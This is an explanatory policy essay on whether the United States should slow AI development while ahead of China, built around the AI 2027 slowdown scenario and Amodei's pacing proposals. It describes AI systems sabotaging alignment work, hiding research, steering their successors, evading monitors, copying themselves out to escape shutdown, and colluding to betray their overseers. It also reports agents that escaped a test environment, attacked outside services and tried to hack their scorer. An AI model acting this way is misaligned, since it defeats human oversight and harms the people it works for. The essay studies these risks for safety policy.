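# Spending a national lead in AI on safety: the argument for slowing down while ahead

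## What it means to spend a lead on safety

Spending a national lead in AI on safety means deliberately slowing down while ahead. The leading country uses the time, staff and computing power this frees to make its own AI systems safe, and lets its rival close part or all of the gap. In the current debate, the leader is the United States and the rival is China. The lead is the time the rival, at its own pace, would need to reach the leader's present capability.

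*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is one detailed version of the idea, a fictional scenario with two endings, a race and a slowdown. In 2026, leaders of AI companies raised a similar idea. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government for help in pacing the field. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down.

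### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. This takes computing power, or compute, which developers also need to run the trained model. In a paper on the US–China contest up to 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

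A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. In AI 2027, the weights of one fictional model take up about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A rival that cannot get the weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain part of the stronger model's ability. RAND, an American research institute, has a scale for the quality of a developer's defences that runs from SL1 to SL5. Defences at SL5 should stop even the most capable states.

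Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and being able to tell that it does. Checking this is a separate problem, because a misaligned system, one that pursues other goals, may still behave well in a test if it detects that it is being tested.

Pacing means improving AI capabilities more slowly than one could, while still using the AI one has. As Amodei (2026) describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm this. The think tank IFP finds the word vague and proposes a narrower policy. Policymakers would name the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, they would push compute and talent out of that research and into safety work or wider use of existing models. AI could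 still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

### Why a few months could matter

A lead of a few months would matter little in most industries. It may matter more in AI because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems.

The usual measure of how much AI speeds up AI research is the research multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define it as the number of weeks a company would need without AI help to make the algorithmic progress it now makes in one week with that help. Algorithmic progress means getting more capability out of the same compute. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

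Suppose the multiplier is 10. The company then makes ten months of algorithmic progress every month. Its overall progress speeds up less. AI 2027 estimates that only about half of normal progress comes from algorithms. The other half comes from adding compute, which doesn't speed up because data centres are built no faster than before. Overall progress therefore runs at about five times the normal rate. If the company keeps this up for three months against a rival with no such help, it makes fifteen months of ordinary progress while the rival makes three, which extends its lead by a year.

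AI systems that improve their successors could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that an AI matching the best human coders, only faster and cheaper, would multiply the speed of AI research by 5, and that one doing the same for the best human AI researchers would multiply it by 25. Their median time between the two is about four months, with wide error margins. On that path, a leader four months ahead would reach the second milestone as its rival reached the first, and would then do research five times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* uses a different model but raises a similar concern, that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. Two things might prevent this: limited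 compute restricts how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of models may take months to train. Forethought thinks both would slow progress but that plausible workarounds exist.

The closest outside look at how much of this is already happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier pace, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes most of the present acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the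 benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust. IFP adds that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

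- Algorithms are only one input to capability, next to training compute. To double the whole, algorithmic progress has to run perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. (This is the figure that corresponds to the research multiplier.)
- Labour is only one input to algorithmic progress, next to compute for experiments. If the two count equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, so 4 to 9 times.
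- Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the figure needed today up to perhaps 10.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and its middle step uses a deliberately simple model. But the estimate roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12.

If AI research is about to speed itself up, a leader has a reason to slow down and a reason not to. Safety work would have the least time to keep pace in the coming period, but giving up a month of the lead then could also set the leader back the most.

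### The argument in four premises

The case for spending a lead comes down to this:

1. Powerful AI that is misaligned is a serious danger.
2. More time for safety work, before such AI exists, reduces the danger.
3. The leader has time to spare.
4. The leader can use that time without losing what the lead protects.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has a strong reason to slow down while ahead. People who disagree about slowing down mostly reject one of the claims or assign it a different number.

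Advocates can now point to an actual incident to illustrate the danger. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident is good evidence that developers do not yet control what their models do, though the scale of a future disaster remains an extrapolation.

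Extra time helps only if there is something useful to do with it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to study the relevant failures in them, whereas current models can teach them a lot. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Both accept that more time reduces the risk, but if Lifland is right, a lead of a few months is too short to make it very small. The premise that time helps is therefore of limited use without an estimate of how much time is needed.

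The time a country gives to safety by slowing down has to come out of its lead. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan estimated that China's best models were "several months or more" behind American ones. The US could not necessarily give all of that time to safety.

How much of a lead can be spent on safety depends on what the lead is for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. If the only goal is to be first, the leader can spend all but a few weeks of its lead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 goes further, arguing that democracies should lead in both developing and deploying AI so that they can shape its rules and norms. That could require keeping a comfortable margin for years, in which case the leader could spend only the part of its lead beyond that margin.

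### The arithmetic of a lead

The simplest way to reckon with a lead is to measure all progress in months of the rival's work. Say the leader is L months ahead. Each calendar month the rival covers one month of work. The leader, having slowed down, covers a fraction f of that. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 − f every month, and the two are level after

L / (1 − f) months.

For a lead of six months:

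| Leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's (f) | Months until parity | Leader's progress by then, in months of the rival's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 18 |
| 1 | never | no limit |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, as the table shows, but if the leader's normal speed equals the rival's, spending the whole lead delays the leader by L for any value of f below 1. Suppose the lead is six months. After twelve months at half speed, the leader stands where it would otherwise have stood after six, so it is delayed by six months, just as it would be if it stopped completely until the rival caught up. The choice of f does change which models safety researchers can work on during the slowdown. A full stop gives them six months with today's models, while half speed gives them a year with models that keep getting stronger. They may learn more from the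 stronger models, but those models may also be more dangerous.

A leader that is normally faster than its rival can slow down without shrinking its lead. If its full speed is s times the rival's, it can slow to 1/s of full speed and still match the rival's pace. With s = 2, the leader can run at half speed indefinitely and keep the lead it has. It gives up the chance to extend that lead, since a year at full speed would have turned a six-month lead into an eighteen-month one.

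Hardware is one reason to think s might be above 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. Ten times the compute will not make research ten times as fast, because research also needs people and ideas. If s were well above 1, the lead would also be growing quickly, so a lead that stays about the same length from year to year suggests that s is close to 1 despite the difference in compute.

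The formula assumes a steady race between two parties who don't copy each other's work. Theft is the most abrupt way for that assumption to fail. If the leader stops with a six-month lead and the rival steals its best model in the second month, the two have equally good models at that point. Distillation also narrows the gap, but only partially and more slowly.

The rival's speed can change as well. More chips or more state support might make it 50 percent faster. It would then catch up in four months instead of six if the leader had stopped, and in six months instead of twelve if the leader had slowed to half the rival's old speed. The rival might also feel able to slow down if it sees the leader do so.

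The assumption that everyone moves at a constant speed also fails if AI progress speeds itself up. Once a rival reaches the point where AI does most of the research, it gets faster as it closes the gap, so the last months of a lead may disappear sooner than the first. Small differences in timing also become large differences in capability, as the multipliers of 5 and 25 illustrate, so six months at one stage of the race can be worth far more than six months at another.

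### Whose lead it is

A national lead is the gap between the best developer in one country and the best developer in another. It is different from a company's lead over its domestic competitors.

To spend its full lead on safety, the United States would have to slow all of its leading developers together. In AI 2027, the fictional American front-runner, OpenBrain, has competitors 3 to 9 months behind it, and China's best developer is about six months behind. Suppose OpenBrain stops alone and everyone else continues at the same speed. After three months, the nearest American competitor catches up and keeps going. OpenBrain has had three months for safety work, but the national lead has fallen from six months to three, and the company now moving ahead may have done none of that work.

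Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic can admit outside evaluators on its own, and has committed to do so. But limits on the speed of progress are part of a separate step that requires coordination with the other companies, and some forms of that coordination are legally difficult without government support.

There are three main positions on the argument. Amodei and others who favor slowing down while ahead think American developers can slow down now, gain meaningful time for safety, and still keep China from overtaking them. Others would continue at full speed because they think the lead is too valuable or too fragile to spend. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. A third group thinks safety needs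 far more time than any lead can provide, and would make a slowdown depend on agreement with the rival. Lifland holds a version of this view, but would pause at once to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious.

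## The slowdown ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues trace month by month what happens after a decision to slow down while ahead. They give figures for most of the steps, so a reader can check whether the numbers for the lead add up. The race and slowdown endings share the same story up to October 2027.

### The warning signs

By the summer of 2027, AI systems do most of the research at OpenBrain, the fictional American front-runner. China's national project, DeepCent, is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model, Agent-2. DeepCent works at about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent.

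In September OpenBrain finishes Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part of it aimed at honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, training couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's rules as a constraint to work around. OpenBrain has also assigned it to design its successor, Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

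The evidence for this is indirect. Agent-3, the older model that supervises Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work. OpenBrain's probes, which scan a model's internal activity for particular topics, also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But the probes often raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable.

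The slowdown ending already depends on some luck, because without the warning signs there would be nothing to vote on. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that a real company would miss such scheming altogether.

### The vote

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and the White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain leaders.

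The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

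The committee votes 6 to 4 in both endings, in one to keep using Agent-4 and in the other to slow down and reassess. Two members changing their votes would be enough to turn one ending into the other.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem in place. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, who fears both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop while it is winning, and the race goes on. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. By 2030 the American and Chinese AIs have agreed on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

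OpenBrain gains a month on China in this ending, but this doesn't help the United States, because it doesn't control the AI that is ahead. The scenario's basic argument for slowing down is that a lead benefits whoever holds it only if their AI does what they want. This argument depends on Agent-4 being misaligned. If the warning signs had been false alarms, the four members who wanted to continue would have been right about the downside of stopping.

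### How OpenBrain spends its lead

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but closes the shared memory its copies use to communicate. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. The alignment team uses these messages to find lies that Agent-4 told earlier, and trains a lie detector on the examples.

OpenBrain had only about ten researchers with experience in aligning superhuman AI. It now brings in several dozen from outside, which makes the team about five times as large. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about past research. Because the isolated copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out how the internal parts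 of a neural network produce its behaviour. Agent-4 had hidden the results to use them on Agent-5. On this evidence, OpenBrain's leaders shut Agent-4 down and restart older models.

Its replacement, Safer-1, is easier to monitor. Many current AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Agent-4 instead reasons in long strings of numbers, which carry far more information than words but can't be read by humans. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 from the older Agent-2 and removes the ability to reason in numbers, so the model has to reason in English. The company also avoids rewarding the reasoning for looking good, since this could teach the model to hide its intentions. Software rewords the text along the way, which makes it hard for the model to hide messages in its choice of words.

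Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4. But it can't plot much without leaving a trace in text that humans read. The alignment team can also see how it is misaligned, which they couldn't with Agent-4.

OpenBrain gives up most of its speed for this transparency. Agent-4 had reached a research multiplier of 70 by then, and Safer-1 barely reaches 20. In August OpenBrain was twice as fast as DeepCent, so it could have halved its speed and kept its lead. Instead its multiplier drops to less than a third of what it was, and it has also spent October training a model weaker than the one it had in September.

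By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar capability. The lead is gone.

Simple arithmetic gives almost the same date. If OpenBrain has a two-month lead and stops completely at the start of October, DeepCent catches up at the start of December. OpenBrain actually falls back and then recovers, but its next model, Safer-2, only matches the October version of Agent-4 when it arrives in January 2028, so its net progress over about three months is close to zero. DeepCent also slows by about 25 percent because of American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on the Chinese. At that speed it needs about two months and three weeks to do what used to take two months, which moves the date to late December and is still consistent with the scenario's other figures.

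Racing would also have added a month to OpenBrain's initial two-month lead by November, so the slowdown leaves that lead at least three months shorter than in the race ending.

### What the two months buy

In return, OpenBrain gets Safer-2, a model that humans can monitor and that has the goals they intended. Researchers develop it by trial and error. They train models in many different ways, read each model's chain of thought to check whether it learned the goals they had specified, and adjust the training. They have to produce many misaligned models before they find a method that works. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the method might include spending something like 40 percent of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1 percent.

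Most of this work would be impossible in two or three months without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. In the scenario, AIs do nearly all the thinking and all the coding, while humans read the results and argue about whether to trust them. With a multiplier of 20, two months of algorithmic research equal 40 ordinary months. If alignment research speeds up by as much, a short lead late in the race could allow several years' worth of safety work.

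OpenBrain can use AI labour for alignment only because it first built a model whose reasoning people can check. If it had kept Agent-4, its research would have been more than three times as fast, but it would have had no good way to know whether that research was honest. The slowdown therefore gives OpenBrain more time for alignment and lets people inspect the work, although the work is slower.

Safer-2 then helps to build Safer-3, a much smarter model with a more advanced design. Humans can no longer follow its reasoning directly, but Safer-2 can. OpenBrain intends to continue having each model oversee the next, so a mistake early in the chain could spread to every later model.

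### How the United States pulls ahead again

OpenBrain needs the government's help to regain the lead it gives up by slowing down. In November, as the lead shrinks, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five largest American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this in exchange for a place in the merged project.

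OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent's stays at 10 percent. The rest of the American compute is in small clusters or is doing work that can't be interrupted.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario, explains in *Why America Wins* why it gives compute so much weight. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. But American chips are spread over many companies, and even Google has only about 15 percent of the world total. If China puts 10 percent of the world's chips into a single project, it comes fairly close to an American front-runner with 15 to 20 percent. The fictional merger removes the disadvantage of having American chips spread over many companies.

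Once AIs do the research, China has a harder time making up for fewer chips with better researchers, because both sides have plenty of researchers and not enough compute to test their ideas. In the forecast behind the scenario, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best humans, speeds up progress only by a factor of 25.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is slightly ahead again. OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a research multiplier of 200, and China's DeepCent-1 has one of 150. American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 percent. If the 150 doesn't already include that slowdown, DeepCent's effective multiplier is 90, less than half of OpenBrain's.

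The president could use this new advantage to give safety work more time. Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors and thinks it could reduce this risk if it could work more carefully. It offers the president three broad options (holding back, racing to defeat China, or making a deal), and he chooses to race.

In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far smarter than the best humans in every field. The tests suggest that it is aligned, but AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some people at OpenBrain beg for more time but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind. If Safer-4 were misaligned, nobody would find out until it was too late, but in the story it happens to be aligned.

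OpenBrain gives up two months of its lead when it has clear signs of danger. It then refuses to give up any more, when its AI is much more powerful and its own staff are unsure whether the safety work succeeded. The compute that makes the first slowdown possible doesn't lead to a second one, which is a strange result for a story about spending a lead on safety.

### What the slowdown leaves unsolved

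China never slows down. DeepCent's developers suspect that their model is misaligned in the same way as Agent-4, but they can't stop without falling behind. They look for an alignment method that barely reduces performance, choose one they all find plausible, and end up with a misaligned superintelligence. The American slowdown doesn't reassure China, because the merger suggests that the United States is about to build an insurmountable lead. In December, China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement but don't reach one.

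The two countries don't make peace until July 2028, when their superintelligences negotiate. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly admits to its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China, and betrays the country in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs then design a successor to enforce their bargain, along with a public treaty that satisfies both governments. The United States does well in the deal because its AI is aligned and has more power behind it. If the United States had used up its lead and not regained an advantage, it would have had less to bargain with.

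The merger also gives control of the most powerful AI in the world to an enlarged Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some members think about seizing power for themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that the committee eventually hands control back to democratic institutions, and also plausible that it keeps control for good. The merger makes the slowdown possible, but it creates this danger even if the alignment work succeeds completely.

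### How seriously to take the ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues warn against reading the slowdown ending as a plan. They call it a forecast of how people might muddle through with a lot of luck and hard work, and say it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Although they don't endorse many of the decisions in it, they do endorse the committee's vote and think slowing down was better than racing.

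AI 2027 developed the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, it went back to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely lead to a future in which humans stay in control. Because that ending was written to succeed, its success isn't evidence that a slowdown of this length would work.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, told Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the people in this ending "barely got by" and never have good reason to be confident. Filan suggested that the ending forecasts what governments would do but is to some degree "wishcasting" about alignment, describing what the writers hope for, and Lifland agreed. The team had no forecast of alignment comparable to its forecast of how fast AI research would speed up. It used whiteboard discussions to work out how the AIs' goals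 would develop, which Lifland considers one of the hardest parts to predict. The multipliers, though uncertain, come from surveys and rough calculations, but nothing similar supports the idea that two or three months are enough to align Safer-2.

Max Harms is harsher in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He admires the scenario as a whole but finds only the race ending realistic, and writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". *AI 2027* already concedes that this ending is optimistic about alignment and that the race is more likely. The remaining disagreement is about how unlikely the good ending is, and which parts of it could happen at all.

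One of Harms's objections is that an AI as clever as Agent-4 would foresee that the committee might shut it down, and would copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres beforehand. Lifland's reply to this kind of argument is that an escaped AI would have little compute and might get caught, whereas one that stays can gain control of the company by being useful. This is convincing as long as the AI expects its makers to keep trusting it, but much less so after the vote, when OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running for a while and starts to uncover its lies. Lifland thinks the case for escape is strongest when an AI has no hope of shaping its successor, and Agent-4 is then close to that position.

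Harms also doubts that political leaders would react so sensibly, because they are used to managing people and would probably ask for better supervision of the existing AI rather than a fundamentally different replacement. The scenario includes that option as the chief executive's compromise, and it is more or less what happens in the race ending. The 6 to 4 vote for a real slowdown requires leaders to accept a remedy that sets them back considerably, on circumstantial evidence.

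A third objection comes from Harms, who expects that if one side stops and goes back to weaker models, the other will overtake it. The scenario is closer to this view than it may seem, since DeepCent does catch up completely, and only the compute advantage and the cyberattacks prevent it from moving ahead. Whether the United States can slow down without being overtaken therefore depends on whether it really has these advantages in reserve and can mobilise them within weeks.

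There are reasons to doubt that it could. The merger goes smoothly because the other companies' leaders cooperate, don't sue, and accept token payments for their compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that if those leaders resisted, the merger would become a huge political and legal nightmare.

Slowing down would be even harder if the companies were close together. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind in July 2027, so it can pause for two months without any of them overtaking it. Lifland now expects a much closer race between companies. The government would then have to slow several companies at once, and those still winning would have less reason to give up their compute.

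The AI Futures Project thinks that China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if export controls stay weak, and that China would be in a strong position if AI research took off only then. When Lifland spoke to Filan, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that beats top human experts at practically all mental work was about 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, though Lifland added that the dates might be earlier in light of recent models. The later such AI arrives, the less the United States can count on spare compute to win back a lead it has used up by slowing down.

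Given these qualifications, the scenario is more informative about how much lead a slowdown uses up than about its benefits. That estimate follows from stated figures, which a reader can dispute one by one. A two-month lead allows about two months without net progress, and after that the leader needs another advantage to stay in the race. AI 2027 had to assume the benefit, an aligned AI at the end of those months.

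According to Lifland, the team also spent some time looking for a good ending that would hold up even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. With a rival so close, it was very hard to justify the geopolitical assumptions that a long slowdown would need. The team's next scenario, published in July 2026, changes those assumptions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox write that the delay depends on a verified deal between the United States and China.

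## The case for slowing down while ahead

A lead longer than the two months in the AI 2027 scenario would leave more time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for a longer lead the year before the scenario came out, and his is still the clearest account of why the length of a lead matters for safety.

### Why two years differ from two months

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects AI systems to take over AI research and squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This would produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human. Nobody knows how to control such systems reliably, and he thinks things could easily go wrong while capabilities change that fast.

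*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter about China, says that the United States may have to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving a large part of its compute from capabilities to alignment research.

If the country stops completely for those six months after starting two years ahead, it still has a lead of eighteen months. If it started two months ahead, China catches up after two months and is four months ahead by the end. Aschenbrenner thinks leaders with a two-month lead wouldn't try to slow down. They would fear China's intelligence explosion and rush through their own, with "no margin at all for safety". Leaders with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it whenever the safety work needed more time.

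Falling four months behind matters so much to him because of the military advantage superintelligence could give. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. If a decade of algorithmic progress fits into one year, two months of that year would produce roughly as much progress as twenty ordinary months.

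Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty that would let both the United States and China slow down, because a country that cheated could gain too much. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. If both sides hold almost nothing, or if the technology is changing quickly, a secret crash programme can put the cheat far ahead. He thinks AI is unstable in this way, at least around the arrival of superintelligence. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere with China and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

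On this view, anything that lengthens the lead is a safety measure, even if it doesn't make models behave better. Aschenbrenner considers security at AI companies the most urgent such measure. He expected better algorithms to become worth as much to Western companies as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and he expected China to steal them unless the companies secured them.

His numbers are illustrations, though. He doesn't estimate how long alignment takes, so the chapter supports the claim that two years are much better than two months, but it doesn't show that two years are enough.

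### How to get a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It sets a target of 12 to 24 months, a lead it argues the United States and its allies could lock in if they act now. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have the talent to compete but not the compute, and that they stay close because of two leaks.

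One way the lead leaks is through access to chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Chinese companies can also rent access to chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Current export law doesn't prevent this because it covers the sale of chips, not remote access to them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate hadn't passed it by May.

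The other leak is distillation. Anthropic describes Chinese developers opening thousands of fraudulent accounts for the purpose.

Anthropic wants the government to close the remote-access gap, spend more on catching smugglers and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants a law stating that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants companies to be able to share information about the attacks more easily with each other and with the government. These measures reinforce each other somewhat, because a company needs a minimum of compute to distil a model effectively. Anthropic's proposal to promote exports of American AI has more to do with market share and influence than with the length of the lead.

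The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In one, the government has acted, and the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. When an American company releases a breakthrough model that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has not stopped the leaks, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by putting its models to use faster in the economy and the military, and by selling cheap AI abroad.

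Most of Anthropic's reasons for wanting the lead concern power. With it, democracies would shape the rules for AI, deter attacks, strengthen their cyber defences and have more leverage over Beijing. The lead also matters for safety, because a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead.

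Whether the leading country is the more careful one also matters. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When a US government testing centre applied a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings are decent evidence about safeguards against misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country would stop if its own AI looked misaligned.

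The paper doesn't propose slowing down. Even in its good scenario for 2028, the United States is still extending its lead, so the plan covers how to gain a lead but leaves open when to use it for safety.

### The case for slowing now

Four months later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He writes that he changed his mind partly because AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI getting better at building the next generation of AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He thinks developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

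Amodei's other reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents' behavior worries him. Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the group tried to hack the system that scored its performance. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

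The two reasons are much stronger together. If AI were advancing slowly, developers could fix the problem behind the incident before the next generation of agents arrived. Fast progress would also be less alarming if current models reliably did what people wanted. Amodei fears that a much more capable swarm will arrive before anyone has fixed the fault that the July swarm revealed.

He would slow only the improvement of capabilities, and he expects that the slower pace would still seem fast. He also wants people to keep getting the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

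His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Without them, outsiders would have no good way to check whether a company had really slowed down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
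3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei followed this with principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

A deal with China is thus worth attempting, but the American slowdown doesn't have to wait for it. Strictly speaking, Amodei doesn't want to spend the lead at all, since he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But he also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and it is hard to do that while keeping the whole lead.

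If the United States and China normally advance at the same speed, a one-year American delay would shorten the US lead by a year, and that lead is only several months. The United States could first build the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. Amodei hopes for a delay of the same length, but using the whole lead would result in the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid.

The alternative is for the United States to give up only the speed it has in excess of China's. Say that dangerous AI is T months away at full American speed, and that this speed is s times China's. If American companies slow to China's pace, those T months become s × T. They gain

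(s − 1) × T months

and keep the lead they have. With s = 2 and T = 12, that is a full year. With s = 1.25 it is three months. If the dangerous level is the swarm Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months, the United States has to be at least twice as fast as China to gain even one year for free.

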